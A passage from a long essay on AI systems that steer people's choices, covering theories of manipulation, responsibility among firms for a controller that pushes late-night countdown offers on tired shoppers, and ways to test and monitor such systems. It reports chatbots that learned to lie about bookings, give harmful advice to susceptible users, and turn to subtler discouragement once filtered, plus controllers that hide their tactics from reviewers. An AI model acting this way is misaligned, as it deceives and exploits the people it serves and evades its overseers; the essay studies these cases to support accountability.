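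Her argument weakens both parts of the case for nudging. Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same counter and can discuss it or complain about it, but users of a personalised feed have no shared arrangement to inspect. A nudge is also easy to avoid partly because it doesn't change in response to the person avoiding it. If a user ignores one prompt from an adaptive system, the system can try another when the user is more likely to respond.

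Personalisation may make steering more respectful. Sunstein argued in *Deciding by Default* (2013) that defaults tailored to individuals can suit them better than one default for all. For example, automatic enrolment in a savings plan may help most employees but hurt one with high-interest debt. A system with access to that employee's finances could leave them out, but its operator could use the same information to sell them another loan.

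Others may doubt that personalised nudges differ in kind from uniform ones. On the hidden-influence view, a concealed nudge is already manipulation when everybody gets the same one, and targeting makes it worse by making it more effective. An open, personalised reminder need not be manipulation. This seems right about individual messages, but Yeung is concerned with the whole system. Each message might be harmless while the sequence, chosen using thousands of earlier reactions, is very hard to notice or resist.

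The experiments give only limited support to Yeung's claim that hypernudges are especially potent. Personal details added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and reacting to each choice brought only a modest gain on the two-squares task. But these experiments were short, and a platform can collect data on its users for years. Yeung makes a stronger case that these systems are hard to see and contest than that they are powerful.

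### Which of a person's preferences should count

The test of whether steering leaves people better off by their own judgement fails when the steering changes that judgement. Sunstein discusses this problem in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2018). The test works if people already had a clear preference that the nudge helps them satisfy, or if they want help with self-control. But if they would be content with whichever option they were nudged towards, the test can't show which option is better for them.

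The same difficulty arises with Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's exercise, because a rule that simply favours earlier or later preferences would treat both cases alike. Earlier preferences sometimes seem to deserve priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision seems to support her autonomy. But Carroll and colleagues' poet, whose assistant keeps him in a life he has come to hate, would be better off if it stopped serving his original ambition.

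Another approach is to ask how a preference came about. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman argues that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. Their reflection must also be free of influences that impair it. Diana, thinking clearly the next morning, would probably accept the nudge. Bob would initially have objected strongly to a plan to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He might not object afterwards, but the material may have damaged the judgement he would use to assess the plan.

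This separates the two cases better than any rule about timing, but someone still has to decide when a person's reflection is impaired. A controller's operator is badly placed to make that decision if it profits from the new preference. A practical alternative is to ask people in advance. Diana could tell the trainer, while rested, whether she wants nudges when she is tired, and could change her answer later. Asking in advance would not work for changes people can't imagine beforehand, such as a new taste for opera. Under Christman's test, it is better to let people discover such tastes through a process they could inspect and would not mind.

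### Five limits on steering

Philosophers who think some steering is permissible disagree about what makes it so, but five limits come up repeatedly. *Openness* means that people can find out that a system is steering them and towards what. Thaler and Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's version, under which governments should not use methods they would be unwilling to defend in public. Any controller can similarly ask whether its method would still work if people knew about it. But openness is not enough, since the recovering alcoholic knew exactly what her colleague was doing and it was still wrong.

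*Consent* requires more than awareness. Sunstein concludes that a person's consent can justify manipulation but that transparency and democratic approval can't. If a smoker asked an app to frighten her whenever she buys cigarettes, the app would be carrying out her own plan. An advertiser couldn't justify subliminal messages just by announcing that he was using them. With trained controllers, it is hard to say what people would be consenting to. Nobody programmed Dezfouli and colleagues' controller to hide rewards where people wouldn't find them, so even its designers could not have described the tactic beforehand. People can more realistically consent to an objective and a list of forbidden methods.

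Some people would judge steering mainly by its benefit to the person. *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (Baron, 2016) proposes two changes to Sunstein's definition of manipulation to make it fit better with utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on welfare. But few philosophers think harm is the only thing wrong with manipulation. Sunstein points out that someone manipulated into buying a car has still been manipulated, even if they come to love it. He also gives a reason to doubt claims of benefit: since people usually know their own interests best, an influencer who manipulates them instead of informing them may well be pursuing some other interest.

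Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be easy to avoid, meaning that people must have the *ability to refuse* it. This ability protects people well against force and threats, but less well against manipulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz observed that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but distorts how they choose among them. Being able to turn a system off therefore gives people little protection if the system has given them no reason to do so.

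The final consideration is the *protection of vulnerable people*. Shen and colleagues argue that an otherwise acceptable nudge can become impermissible when the user is vulnerable, when there is an imbalance of power, or when the effects are hard to reverse. An average benefit isn't enough because a system can still harm a minority of users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did when it gave harmful advice to the 2% who welcomed it. But a system can protect vulnerable users individually only if it can recognise them, and whoever controls the system can use the same ability to exploit them. Limits that apply to everyone, such as a ban on encouraging drug use, avoid this problem but prevent some useful personalisation.

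### The objection from power

All five limits concern how a system treats people. A different objection is that nobody should have this much power over others, however well they use it. It draws on a tradition in political philosophy that Philip Pettit revived in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit understands freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

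Sunstein describes an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in 2012. Those who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive posts themselves, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative ones. He says people were alarmed by the implication that a platform could change its users' feelings if it wanted to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's measure, performative power, similarly depends on what a firm could do to its users rather than what it has done.

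Taken literally, the objection is too broad, because cafeteria managers and teachers also have some power to steer people. It is most convincing when the power is large, people can't easily leave, and nobody can hold the operator to account. The remedy is also different, because a promise to use a controller only for users' benefit would leave the operator's power intact. Giving users a say over the objective, or letting an outside body veto it, would reduce that power even if the controller's behaviour stayed the same.

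The objection also explains why it is troubling that the same predictor can serve opposite objectives, as it did for the greedy and fair partners. Its owner can switch from helping people to exploiting them, and those people may have no way of knowing.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Several of these accounts assume that the manipulator has a mind. Sunstein holds that manipulation must be intentional. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards Noggle's as the most significant recent account. Noggle's account depends on what the influencer believes is ideal for the target. If a controller is only a network that maximises clicks, it has no such beliefs, so it can't manipulate anyone in Noggle's sense. Its designers could, but only if they meant to lead people astray. Williams and colleagues' training method produced a chatbot that lied about bookings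 though nobody had asked it to, and on Noggle's account it is hard to say who manipulated the user.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four factors: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It proposes that a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", nobody has to decide whether the system has a mind. The definition leaves out harm, so a system can manipulate people for their own good, although harm clearly affects how wrong the manipulation is.

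Intent here means that the system's behaviour depends on its effect on the person. Kasirzadeh and Evans' test for user tampering checks for something similar. If a recommender would behave the same way without the power to change users' preferences, the changes it causes are probably side effects.

This doesn't make manipulation so common that an alarm clock counts. An alarm clock also acts as if it intended to change someone, but it isn't covert and doesn't adjust its behaviour to the sleeper. A more serious objection is that manipulation is wrong because it shows disrespect, which a network can't do. That may be true, but the user's decision is just as distorted whether or not the system has a mind. The people who deploy the system can also show disrespect. On Klenk's account, a firm has a manipulator's attitude if it chooses a controller for its results without caring whether it gives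 people reasons. This doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the firm and everyone else involved.

### Four experiments judged by the same limits

The table applies four of the limits to experiments already described. The consent entries are judgements about whether people could agree to the method if they knew about it, since people who agree to play a game haven't necessarily agreed to how it steers them.

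| Limit | Choice between two squares | Fair partner in the investment game | Planner for the shared fund | Altered explanations that improve accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | No, because the method hides rewards | Partial: people see the repayments but not the plan | Partial: players can know the aim but not the network's reasons | No, because people take the scores for the AI's own reasons |
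| Consent | Telling people would probably spoil the method | People could agree to aim for equal earnings | Players could agree to a published rule | Telling people would probably spoil the method |
| Benefit to the person | None | Depends on how much they invest | Higher earnings on average, but some players lose out | Better decisions in three of the four tasks |
| Ability to refuse | People can switch squares but can't see why they should | People can invest nothing | Players can keep their money but can't choose another planner | People can ignore the scores but don't know they have reason to |

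None of the four objectives protects vulnerable people. The fund planner, for example, responds to what players return, so it may treat someone who has misunderstood the game like someone who is being selfish. People also have no control over any of the four objectives, so the objection from power applies to all of them, though weakly, because the games were short and the stakes small.

The accounts agree most clearly about the experiment in which people chose between two squares. The influence was hidden. The designers knew that both squares carried the same number of rewards and trained the controller to make people favour one, which is an attempt to lead them astray. People also lacked the information they needed to deliberate usefully. The experiment is excusable because each reward was worth one cent and the purpose was research. A shop that used the same tactic to sell a more expensive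 product would have neither excuse. It also couldn't easily argue that people tolerate misdirection in games, because its customers wouldn't know they had an opponent.

The accounts disagree about the fair partner, which repays generously at the start to encourage investment, as the greedy partner does. On Noggle's account, only the greedy partner is manipulative, because trust in the fair one is justified. The two are much harder to tell apart on the hidden-influence view, because both follow a plan that the volunteer can't see. Noggle's answer seems better, since people often build trust by being generous first, and this is hard to object to if they go on to deserve that trust.

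However, a partner who is fair in the researchers' sense, dividing the earnings equally, can still leave the volunteer worse off. A volunteer who invests *x* of their 20 units with such a partner ends the round with 10 + *x*, so they gain only by investing more than 10. A cautious volunteer who invests 5 ends up with 15, and might reasonably prefer to invest nothing and keep the 20.

The fund planner works mainly by changing what players receive for contributing, which they can weigh as they would any other price. It isn't a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, because it significantly changes players' economic incentives, and in Raz's terms it changes their options more than how they choose. Philosophers who regard some manipulation as pressure might still object to how it cuts off players who keep too much. But after Koster and colleagues replaced the network with a short rule and explained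 it to the players, little about the planner would count as manipulation under any of these accounts.

The distribution of earnings is a larger problem for the planner. Even when the fund lasted, at least one player was often inactive by the end. Higher total earnings are a poor justification to that player, who did not choose total earnings as the objective. A group could vote on the rule beforehand, but a majority might still choose a rule that works badly for a few players.

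The altered explanations are the hardest case. They mostly led to better decisions, and the person with most at stake was often someone other than the decision-maker, such as a defendant, so a utilitarian could reasonably approve. But their scores did not describe how the AI had reached its advice. Noggle considers it manipulative to deliberately give people a belief one thinks false, even if it leads them to the right decision. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, says that getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason can be manipulation.

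On the middle position, whether steering is acceptable depends on whether an honest method would have done as well. Li and Yin could have used an honest method by showing people the controller's target, which combined human judgement with the AI's advice, and saying where it came from. People might have trusted the target less than an explanation, in which case their accuracy would have improved less. The smaller gain could be worth accepting, because people who rely on explanations can't tell helpful alterations from harmful ones.

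## Who is responsible for what the combined system does

Even when everyone agrees that a system wrongs the people it steers, it can be hard to say who is responsible, because different firms often build, train and use its parts.

A supplier licenses a predictor trained on shopping records from many websites. A developer freezes it and trains a controller against it to maximise total spending. An online shop installs the controller, which decides which offers each customer sees and when. The shop pays the developer a share of any extra sales, and the developer pays the supplier a flat fee.

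During training, the controller learns that countdown offers work best on tired people late at night, so it shows few by day and many after midnight. One customer, a nurse who browses after late shifts, spends several hundred pounds on things she doesn't want. Nobody at the three firms wrote a rule about tired people. The predictor has no input for tiredness, but it uses the time of day, typing speed and time spent browsing.

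Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, describes organisations in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, adds that machine learning increases the number of contributors, because firms build on models that other firms have trained. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another.

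### The firms' defences

The supplier's predictor estimates how each customer would respond to each possible offer. The main use of such estimates is to choose offers, so a firm that sells them knows its clients will probably use them for steering, even if it doesn't know towards what. The supplier can say that it only forecasts and never chose an offer, and that a shop could use a sales forecast to decide how many staff it needs. But that decision requires only an estimate of how much people will buy.

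Thompson rejects a supplier's excuse that another firm would have sold the developer something similar, because it would clear every possible supplier and leave nobody responsible. He counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other action been enough to produce it.

The developer can say that the controller only maximises a number and found the late-night tactic by itself. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives a philosophical argument for this kind of defence. He holds that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. A machine that learns can behave in ways its manual does not describe.

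Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings, and the operator had no more control over it. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for the lift's behaviour, although the manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without a warning.

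His argument applies better to the lift than to the shop's controller. The lift keeps learning after installation and fails once, whereas the controller finished learning beforehand and repeats its tactic every night. The developer could have found the pattern by running the controller on simulated customers at different hours. Thompson's standard for ignorance also counts against the developer. Under that standard, managers can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they were in a position to know that mistakes of that kind were likely. Williams and colleagues' chatbot had already learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful advice, so a developer should expect a controller to find the people who are easiest to influence.

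People also seem to accept wrongdoing more readily when they don't have to spell it out. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they wrote rules for what a machine should report for each roll. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

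In that task, a machine could raise profits only by cheating, so people could guess what the dial would do. A shop can raise spending honestly, so choosing that objective isn't a request for anything wrong. Still, the experiment makes "nobody wrote that rule" a poor defence, because not having to write the rule may be what makes people comfortable with the result. They may also escape some of the blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports a stylised experiment in which people tended to judge a bad outcome more leniently if someone had delegated the task to a machine instead of a person.

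The shop can say it only bought a tool, and at first this is the best of the three defences. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a buyer may not know about a risk because its suppliers keep what they know confidential, because they don't know about the risk either, or because it arises only when the parts interact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that owning the finished system doesn't by itself make a firm responsible for layers it can't control.

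But the shop can see its returns, complaints and hourly sales. If returns of late-night purchases rise for two months and nobody asks why, the shop is negligent. It could also switch off countdown offers after midnight without understanding how the controller works. Its responsibility therefore grows the longer it uses the system.

### Blaming the nearest person

All three firms can say that their customer, the nurse, chose freely, because she pressed the button and could have closed the app. But people often blame whoever is closest to a failure, even when that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

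One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also put off dealing with a filter that had been causing trouble for weeks. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that blaming them hid the decisions of people with more control.

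In the late-night case, the people closest to the purchase are the nurse and perhaps a junior employee who approved the shop's campaign. The shop could test its claim that customers choose freely by showing randomly chosen customers the same offers at either 3 pm or 1 am, then asking them two days later whether they still wanted what they had bought. If regret were equally common in both groups, the shop's defence would be stronger. Sales figures alone wouldn't show whether customers chose freely, because some people prefer to shop at night.

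### Answering for the objective

Nobody can reasonably blame the controller itself, whether or not a system without intent can manipulate people. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that a person can always be held responsible, because someone chooses an objective before any machine learning begins. Others then choose the training data, the setting and the safeguards. Hilbert compares the designer of an unpredictable system to the maker of a fair die, who sets the odds but can't control each roll. How responsible each party is depends on how specifically it intended the output and on what it knew or should have known.

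"It only maximises a number" is a weak defence, since the developer chose the number. Chai and Railton (2025) similarly observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set most AI agents' goals, while the agents work out the steps. But tracing an outcome to someone's choice doesn't show that the person could have foreseen it. In Hilbert's account, fault still depends largely on whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, a point Matthias would dispute.

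A stricter view is that whoever sets the objective and profits from it must answer for the results, whether or not they foresaw them. Cooper and colleagues support strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for a range of harms that many people contribute to. It shifts the burden of bad luck from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. It also removes the incentive to avoid looking for risks, which developers would have if they were liable only for harms they foresaw.

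Holding people to account for something they couldn't have known may seem unjust, but it is less so if they have to pay compensation rather than accept blame, a distinction Cooper and colleagues also draw. The developer and the shop could owe the nurse a refund even if neither had been careless, because they chose or accepted spending as the objective and both gain from every extra sale. The supplier earns a flat fee, so it would owe her something only if it was at fault. The developer shouldn't be able to avoid liability by letting the shop pick the objective from a menu the developer wrote.

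Compensation doesn't settle who did wrong. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the late-night case looks fragmented. The supplier sold forecasts of people's responses without a warning, the developer didn't check what its controller had learned, and the shop ignored its returns.

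Thompson warns that, in large organisations, these individual failings may not account for all of the harm. He proposes appointing specific people to look for flaws in the organisation's design and correct them or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the job is neglected. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, although the people who know most about an organisation often depend on it. The three firms could appoint such an overseer for the combined system. Elish's work suggests that the overseer must also be able to stop or change the system, since otherwise the firms would only have hired someone to take the blame.

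### Testing what each part contributed

An investigator can learn what each part contributed by changing one thing at a time, retraining the controller and comparing the resulting policies. In Dezfouli and colleagues' investment game, for example, the same predictor produced a greedy partner under one objective and a fair partner under another.

The investigator tests the predictor's role by keeping the spending objective and training a new controller against another supplier's predictor. If that controller also waits until midnight, the tactic probably reflects something true about customers, or an error that both predictors share. If it doesn't, the tactic depended on something particular to the first predictor. The investigator tests the objective's role by keeping the original predictor and subtracting the value of returned goods from the score, which also requires a forecast of returns.

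Removing the hour requires retraining both the predictor and the controller without it. If the investigator only blanks it out in the finished system, the controller receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Even after retraining, the controller may still target tired people, because slow typing and long browsing also indicate tiredness. A shop that deletes the hour may therefore be wrong to announce that it has solved the problem.

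The investigator can then give each controller the same simulated customer at 3 pm and at 1 am, changing nothing else, and compare how often it shows a countdown offer at each time. Total sales are a poor substitute for this comparison. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, a recommender that changed its users' preferences earned about as much as a crude one that didn't.

One training run of each version isn't enough, because just changing the order of the training examples can noticeably change how a model performs, as Cooper and colleagues point out. If the late-night tactic appears in nine of ten runs trained with the hour and two of ten trained without it, the hour probably matters. With only one run of each, the investigator could easily have seen no difference.

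### Why the contributions may not add up

These tests compare what controllers do, but measuring harm requires real customers. Suppose the investigator runs trials with volunteers who can return anything for free, and counts the late-night purchases they regret. The table gives invented figures for regretted purchases per 1,000 customers per month. The basic predictor uses only past purchases.

| Predictor | Objective: spending minus returns | Objective: spending |
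|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 14 |
| Licensed | 12 | 50 |

The full system causes 40 more regretted purchases than the version with the basic predictor and the milder objective. Adding only the licensed predictor to that version causes 2 more, and adding only the spending objective causes 4 more, so each firm can truthfully say that its part is nearly harmless on its own. But replacing the predictor in the full system prevents 36, and changing the objective prevents 38, so a customer can truthfully say that either firm could have prevented almost all the harm. The separate effects total 6 when the parts are added and 74 when they are removed, because most of the harm requires both parts.

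The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides such a total by averaging what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be combined. Here the two shares are

predictor: ½ · (12 − 10) + ½ · (50 − 14) = 19,

objective: ½ · (14 − 10) + ½ · (50 − 12) = 21.

They add up to 40, as they should. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use the same method to divide a group's blame among its members and show that no other method has certain desirable properties.

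However, the shares depend on which contributions the investigator counts. None of the extra harm occurs unless the shop installs the system. If the investigator counts that decision as a third contribution, the shares become about 12 for the predictor, 13 for the objective and 14 for the shop. The supplier's share falls by a third, although the harm is the same. The calculation also leaves out what each firm knew.

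*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's choice would make a difference. The degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any of the winner's supporters could have changed the result, so each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each has a degree of 1/6. In the late-night case, either the supplier or the developer could have prevented most of the harm by changing its own part, so both have a degree of 1 for that part of the harm.

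Their measure of blame then averages this degree over the situations a party considered possible. A supplier that saw a 10% chance of such a system being built, and no chance of contributing to the harm otherwise, would have a degree of blame of 0.1. The supplier could lower that figure by never asking what clients planned, so it would be fairer to use the beliefs of a careful supplier.

The Shapley value is useful for dividing a bill once the firms have agreed who is included. Chockler and Halpern's measure is better for deciding who has to answer for the outcome, because one firm's responsibility doesn't shrink when another firm is also responsible.

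### The records that accountability needs

An investigator can't run these tests years later unless the firms have kept the right records.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Each version of the predictor, with its parameters | Retraining the controller under the original conditions and checking whether an update introduced the tactic |
| The objective, who chose it and every later change | Tracing the spending target to a person and a date |
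| Constraints, including any that the firms rejected | Finding out whether someone proposed a limit on late-night offers and why the firms didn't adopt it |
| Training runs, including discarded controllers | Checking how often the tactic appeared and whether the developer picked the most aggressive version |
| Known weaknesses, with dates and the people informed | Establishing what each firm knew and when |

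No firm in the late-night case would hold all of these records. The shop has no contract with the supplier and may not know its name. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues on this "accountability horizon", which limits a firm's view of the supply chain to little more than its own contractual partners. Contracts could require each firm to pass its records along the chain, or an independent body could hold them if the firms want to protect trade secrets.

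Firms also have a reason to keep poor records, since good ones can be used against them. Hilbert suggests reversing the burden of proof when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, so that the company must show it took adequate care. A developer with no training records would then be in a worse position than one whose records showed an honest mistake. The shop's records of what the controller does to customers are part of monitoring during use.

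### What a supplier owes when it cannot see later uses

A supplier of a general behaviour predictor can't foresee everything its clients will do with it. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), this difficulty helps explain a general reluctance to hold the makers of general-purpose systems liable for later harms. It would be unreasonable to expect the supplier to guarantee that nobody will misuse its product.

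But some uses are easy to foresee, and raising spending is probably the most obvious. Without knowing anything about its clients, the supplier could train a simple controller against the predictor to maximise spending, and see which customers it targets and when, before selling the predictor. In the late-night case, this test would probably have revealed the tactic, and the supplier could have warned the developer or offered a version without the inputs that indicate tiredness.

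The supplier should also say what the predictor is suitable for and where it hasn't been tested. Cooper and colleagues note that a supplier's duty to state a component's limits is hard to separate from a buyer's duty to check that the component suits the purpose. Unlike any single buyer, the supplier may hear about the same problem from several shops, so it should collect such reports and pass them on to all its clients.

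Warnings can also be misused. If the supplier warns that people are easiest to persuade after midnight, an unscrupulous shop learns when to advertise. The supplier could publish a general warning and give the details only to clients who agree not to target tired people, but it can't easily enforce such an agreement against a shop it has never dealt with. If it releases the model publicly, it can't recall the copies, so it would be safer to leave out the sensitive inputs from the start, even though a medicine-reminder service might then predict less accurately when its users will respond.

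Oh and Gobet showed that small models can predict behaviour well in familiar situations, so someone else with enough shopping records could still train a predictor that includes those inputs. This limits how much harm a supplier can prevent by being careful, but it doesn't excuse carelessness.

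## How the combined system can be tested, monitored and stopped

Each firm in the late-night case could have tested its own part and found little wrong. A predictor can pass an accuracy test whether its forecasts will be used for a medicine reminder or a scam, because the test measures only how well it forecasts people's choices. Testing the controller alone doesn't work either, because a controller like the one in Dezfouli and colleagues' choice task can't run without a predictor, and with the wrong one it looks weaker than it is.

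Overseers have to test the predictor and the controller together, with the objective the controller will have in use. They can do this before release and again while the system is running. A review before training can prevent some problems with less effort. People whom the system has steered also need a remedy.

### Before training: the objective and the permitted uses

Reviewers can start by asking which behaviour would score highest on the system's objective alone. If a shop's system is scored on customer spending, that behaviour includes selling people things they will regret buying. Reviewers can then change the objective, for example by subtracting returned purchases or penalising shifts in customers' preferences, or remove options such as countdown offers.

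The same predictor can serve opposite objectives, so approval should cover a predictor together with a stated objective, and a new objective should require a new review. Reviewers can ask how each input serves that objective. For example, a medicine reminder may need the time of day but probably not the user's typing speed.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) offers a checklist for this kind of review, organised around seven requirements such as human oversight and transparency. An accompanying list of possible measures includes correcting, redesigning or restricting a system that manipulates people unacceptably. Prégent and Grinbaum wrote both for three-hour training sessions and present the checklist as a deliberately incomplete reminder. In early pilots, participants had trouble connecting the problems they found to the relevant requirement. The pilots tested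 the training, so they do not show whether such a review stops harmful systems.

The reviewers should write down how large an effect on people would require stopping the system, and who has the authority to stop it. Both decisions are harder to make once the system is earning money.

### Before release: whom the controller moves, how far and by what tactic

With a trained controller and a frozen predictor, a tester can run thousands of simulated people through the system twice, once with the controller and once with a neutral version that ignores the predictor. For each simulated person *i*, the tester calculates

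shiftᵢ = P(target action | *i*, controller) − P(target action | *i*, neutral version).

The average shift can be small even when the controller moves some people a lot. If it moves 2% of people by 20 percentage points and leaves everyone else alone, the average shift is only 0.4 points. The tester should therefore also look at the largest shifts and at what the people who shifted most have in common.

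To find the tactic, the tester can change one detail of a simulated person at a time, as in the comparison of offers at 3 pm and 1 am. When the controller picks from a list of candidate messages, the tester can also compare the message it sends with the ones it rejects. This will show whether the controller regularly rejects accurate messages in favour of alarming ones, even when each alarming message looks acceptable by itself.

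A test that uses the controller's own predictor repeats that predictor's mistakes. If the predictor overrates a message, the tester will too. It is more dangerous for the predictor to miss a harm. If it has learned only from purchases, it can't forecast regret, so the test will show no regret however much the controller causes. The controller doesn't aim to cause regret in that case, but it still can.

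Testers can reduce this problem by using a second predictor that a different team trained on different records. Zeng and colleagues similarly exposed their agent's weakness by giving it a different simulated customer. Two predictors can still share an error, particularly if both teams recorded only purchases, so testers should then run a small trial with informed, paid volunteers.

### During use: comparing steered people with a holdout group

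After release, the operator can measure the effect of steering on real users by keeping a *holdout group* of randomly chosen users whom the controller does not steer. Because the choice is random, a difference between the holdout group and the steered users that is too large to be luck must come from the steering.

Suppose that 50% of unsteered customers buy an extended warranty and that the controller raises this to 52%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's *power*) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people it needs in each group is

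n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ at 0.50 and p₂ at 0.52, this gives

n = 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004 ≈ 9,800.

No customer could tell from her own choices alone that steering had made her two percentage points more likely to buy a warranty. Even if she could turn the steering on and off, she would need about 9,800 similar choices in each condition, which would take more than five years at ten choices a day. For a shop with ten million customers, the same increase would mean 200,000 extra warranties sold.

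The holdout group can be smaller when the steered group is very large, because nearly all the uncertainty then comes from the holdout group. About 4,900 people, or 0.05% of the shop's customers, are enough to detect the same rise, so cost is a weak reason not to have a holdout group. Detecting smaller effects takes many more people.

| Rise to detect | People needed in each of two equal groups |
|---|---|
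| 50% to 55% | 1,600 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,000 |
| 50% to 50.4% | 245,000 |

The last row shows the average effect of a controller that moves 2% of people by 20 points. If the operator examines those people separately, it needs only about 90 of them in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 70%, and 4,500 customers would include 90. But the operator has to decide in advance which kinds of people to examine. If it tests 20 kinds at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm even if the steering has no effect. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25% corrects for this, but raises the number needed in each group from 90 to about 170.

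The comparison also depends on what the holdout group sees. Firms often test a new version against the old one, as Twitter did with its notification policy. That measures the difference between two ways of steering but not the effect they share. The operator should choose a neutral version before the test, such as listing items by date, because it could otherwise pick one that makes its controller look harmless.

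A holdout test should measure more than the system's objective. Comparing only sales will show whether the controller works, but to find harm, the operator has to ask both the holdout group and the steered group about regret, or about their beliefs if the system is a chatbot. The operator must count everyone originally assigned to either group, including those who have left, since the unhappiest people may leave first. The holdout group has to stay in place long enough for slow changes in taste to appear. People in it may also hear about products from steered friends, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

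### What complaints and human review miss

Only people who notice the steering can complain about it, and the experiments with altered explanations and false claims suggest that many don't. A fall in complaints may therefore mean that the steering has become milder or harder to see. If an operator adds a penalty for complaints to the system's objective, the steering is more likely to become harder to see, much as filtering led Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot to replace lies with subtler discouragement.

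Reviewers who check the system's messages for manipulative cues may not be able to tell how much those messages influence people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other only to pursue the goal, without deceiving anyone or inventing facts. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions on policy.

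A reviewer who counted manipulative cues would have judged one chatbot more than three times as bad as the other. That judgement may be right about how the chatbots treated people, since trying to manipulate someone can be wrong even when it fails, but it is a poor guide to their effects. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other groups was associated with more change in beliefs. These are correlations, so the cues may not have caused the differences.

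A person who approves each message before the system sends it might stop an obvious lie, but would miss a tactic such as sending countdown offers late at night. An offer sent at 1 am looks the same as one sent at 3 pm, so the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of offers.

### Stopping the system and offering people a way out

When the holdout comparison crosses the limit the reviewers set, someone has to be able to switch the controller off, and the service needs something to run in its place. The neutral version is the obvious choice because the holdout group already uses it. An operator without a neutral version may hesitate to stop a harmful controller because the shop would have nothing to display.

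Restoring an earlier version of the software does not undo the harm already done to users. Most of the opinion change in the persuasion experiments faded within months, but customers do not get their money back just because time passes. The operator should use its records to find everyone exposed to the harmful tactic and offer them a refund or correction without waiting to be asked.

People also need *notice* that a system is steering them. A customer needs to know the system's objective to decide whether she minds, so "We choose offers that we expect to make you spend more" is a much more useful notice than "We personalise your experience". Notice would probably weaken the steering without ending it, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias did.

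The fairer way to decide an appeal is to check only whether the customer received a tactic that the operator's own comparison has shown to be harmful. Requiring her to prove that the steering changed her decision would make the appeal process useless, because she can't know what she would otherwise have done.

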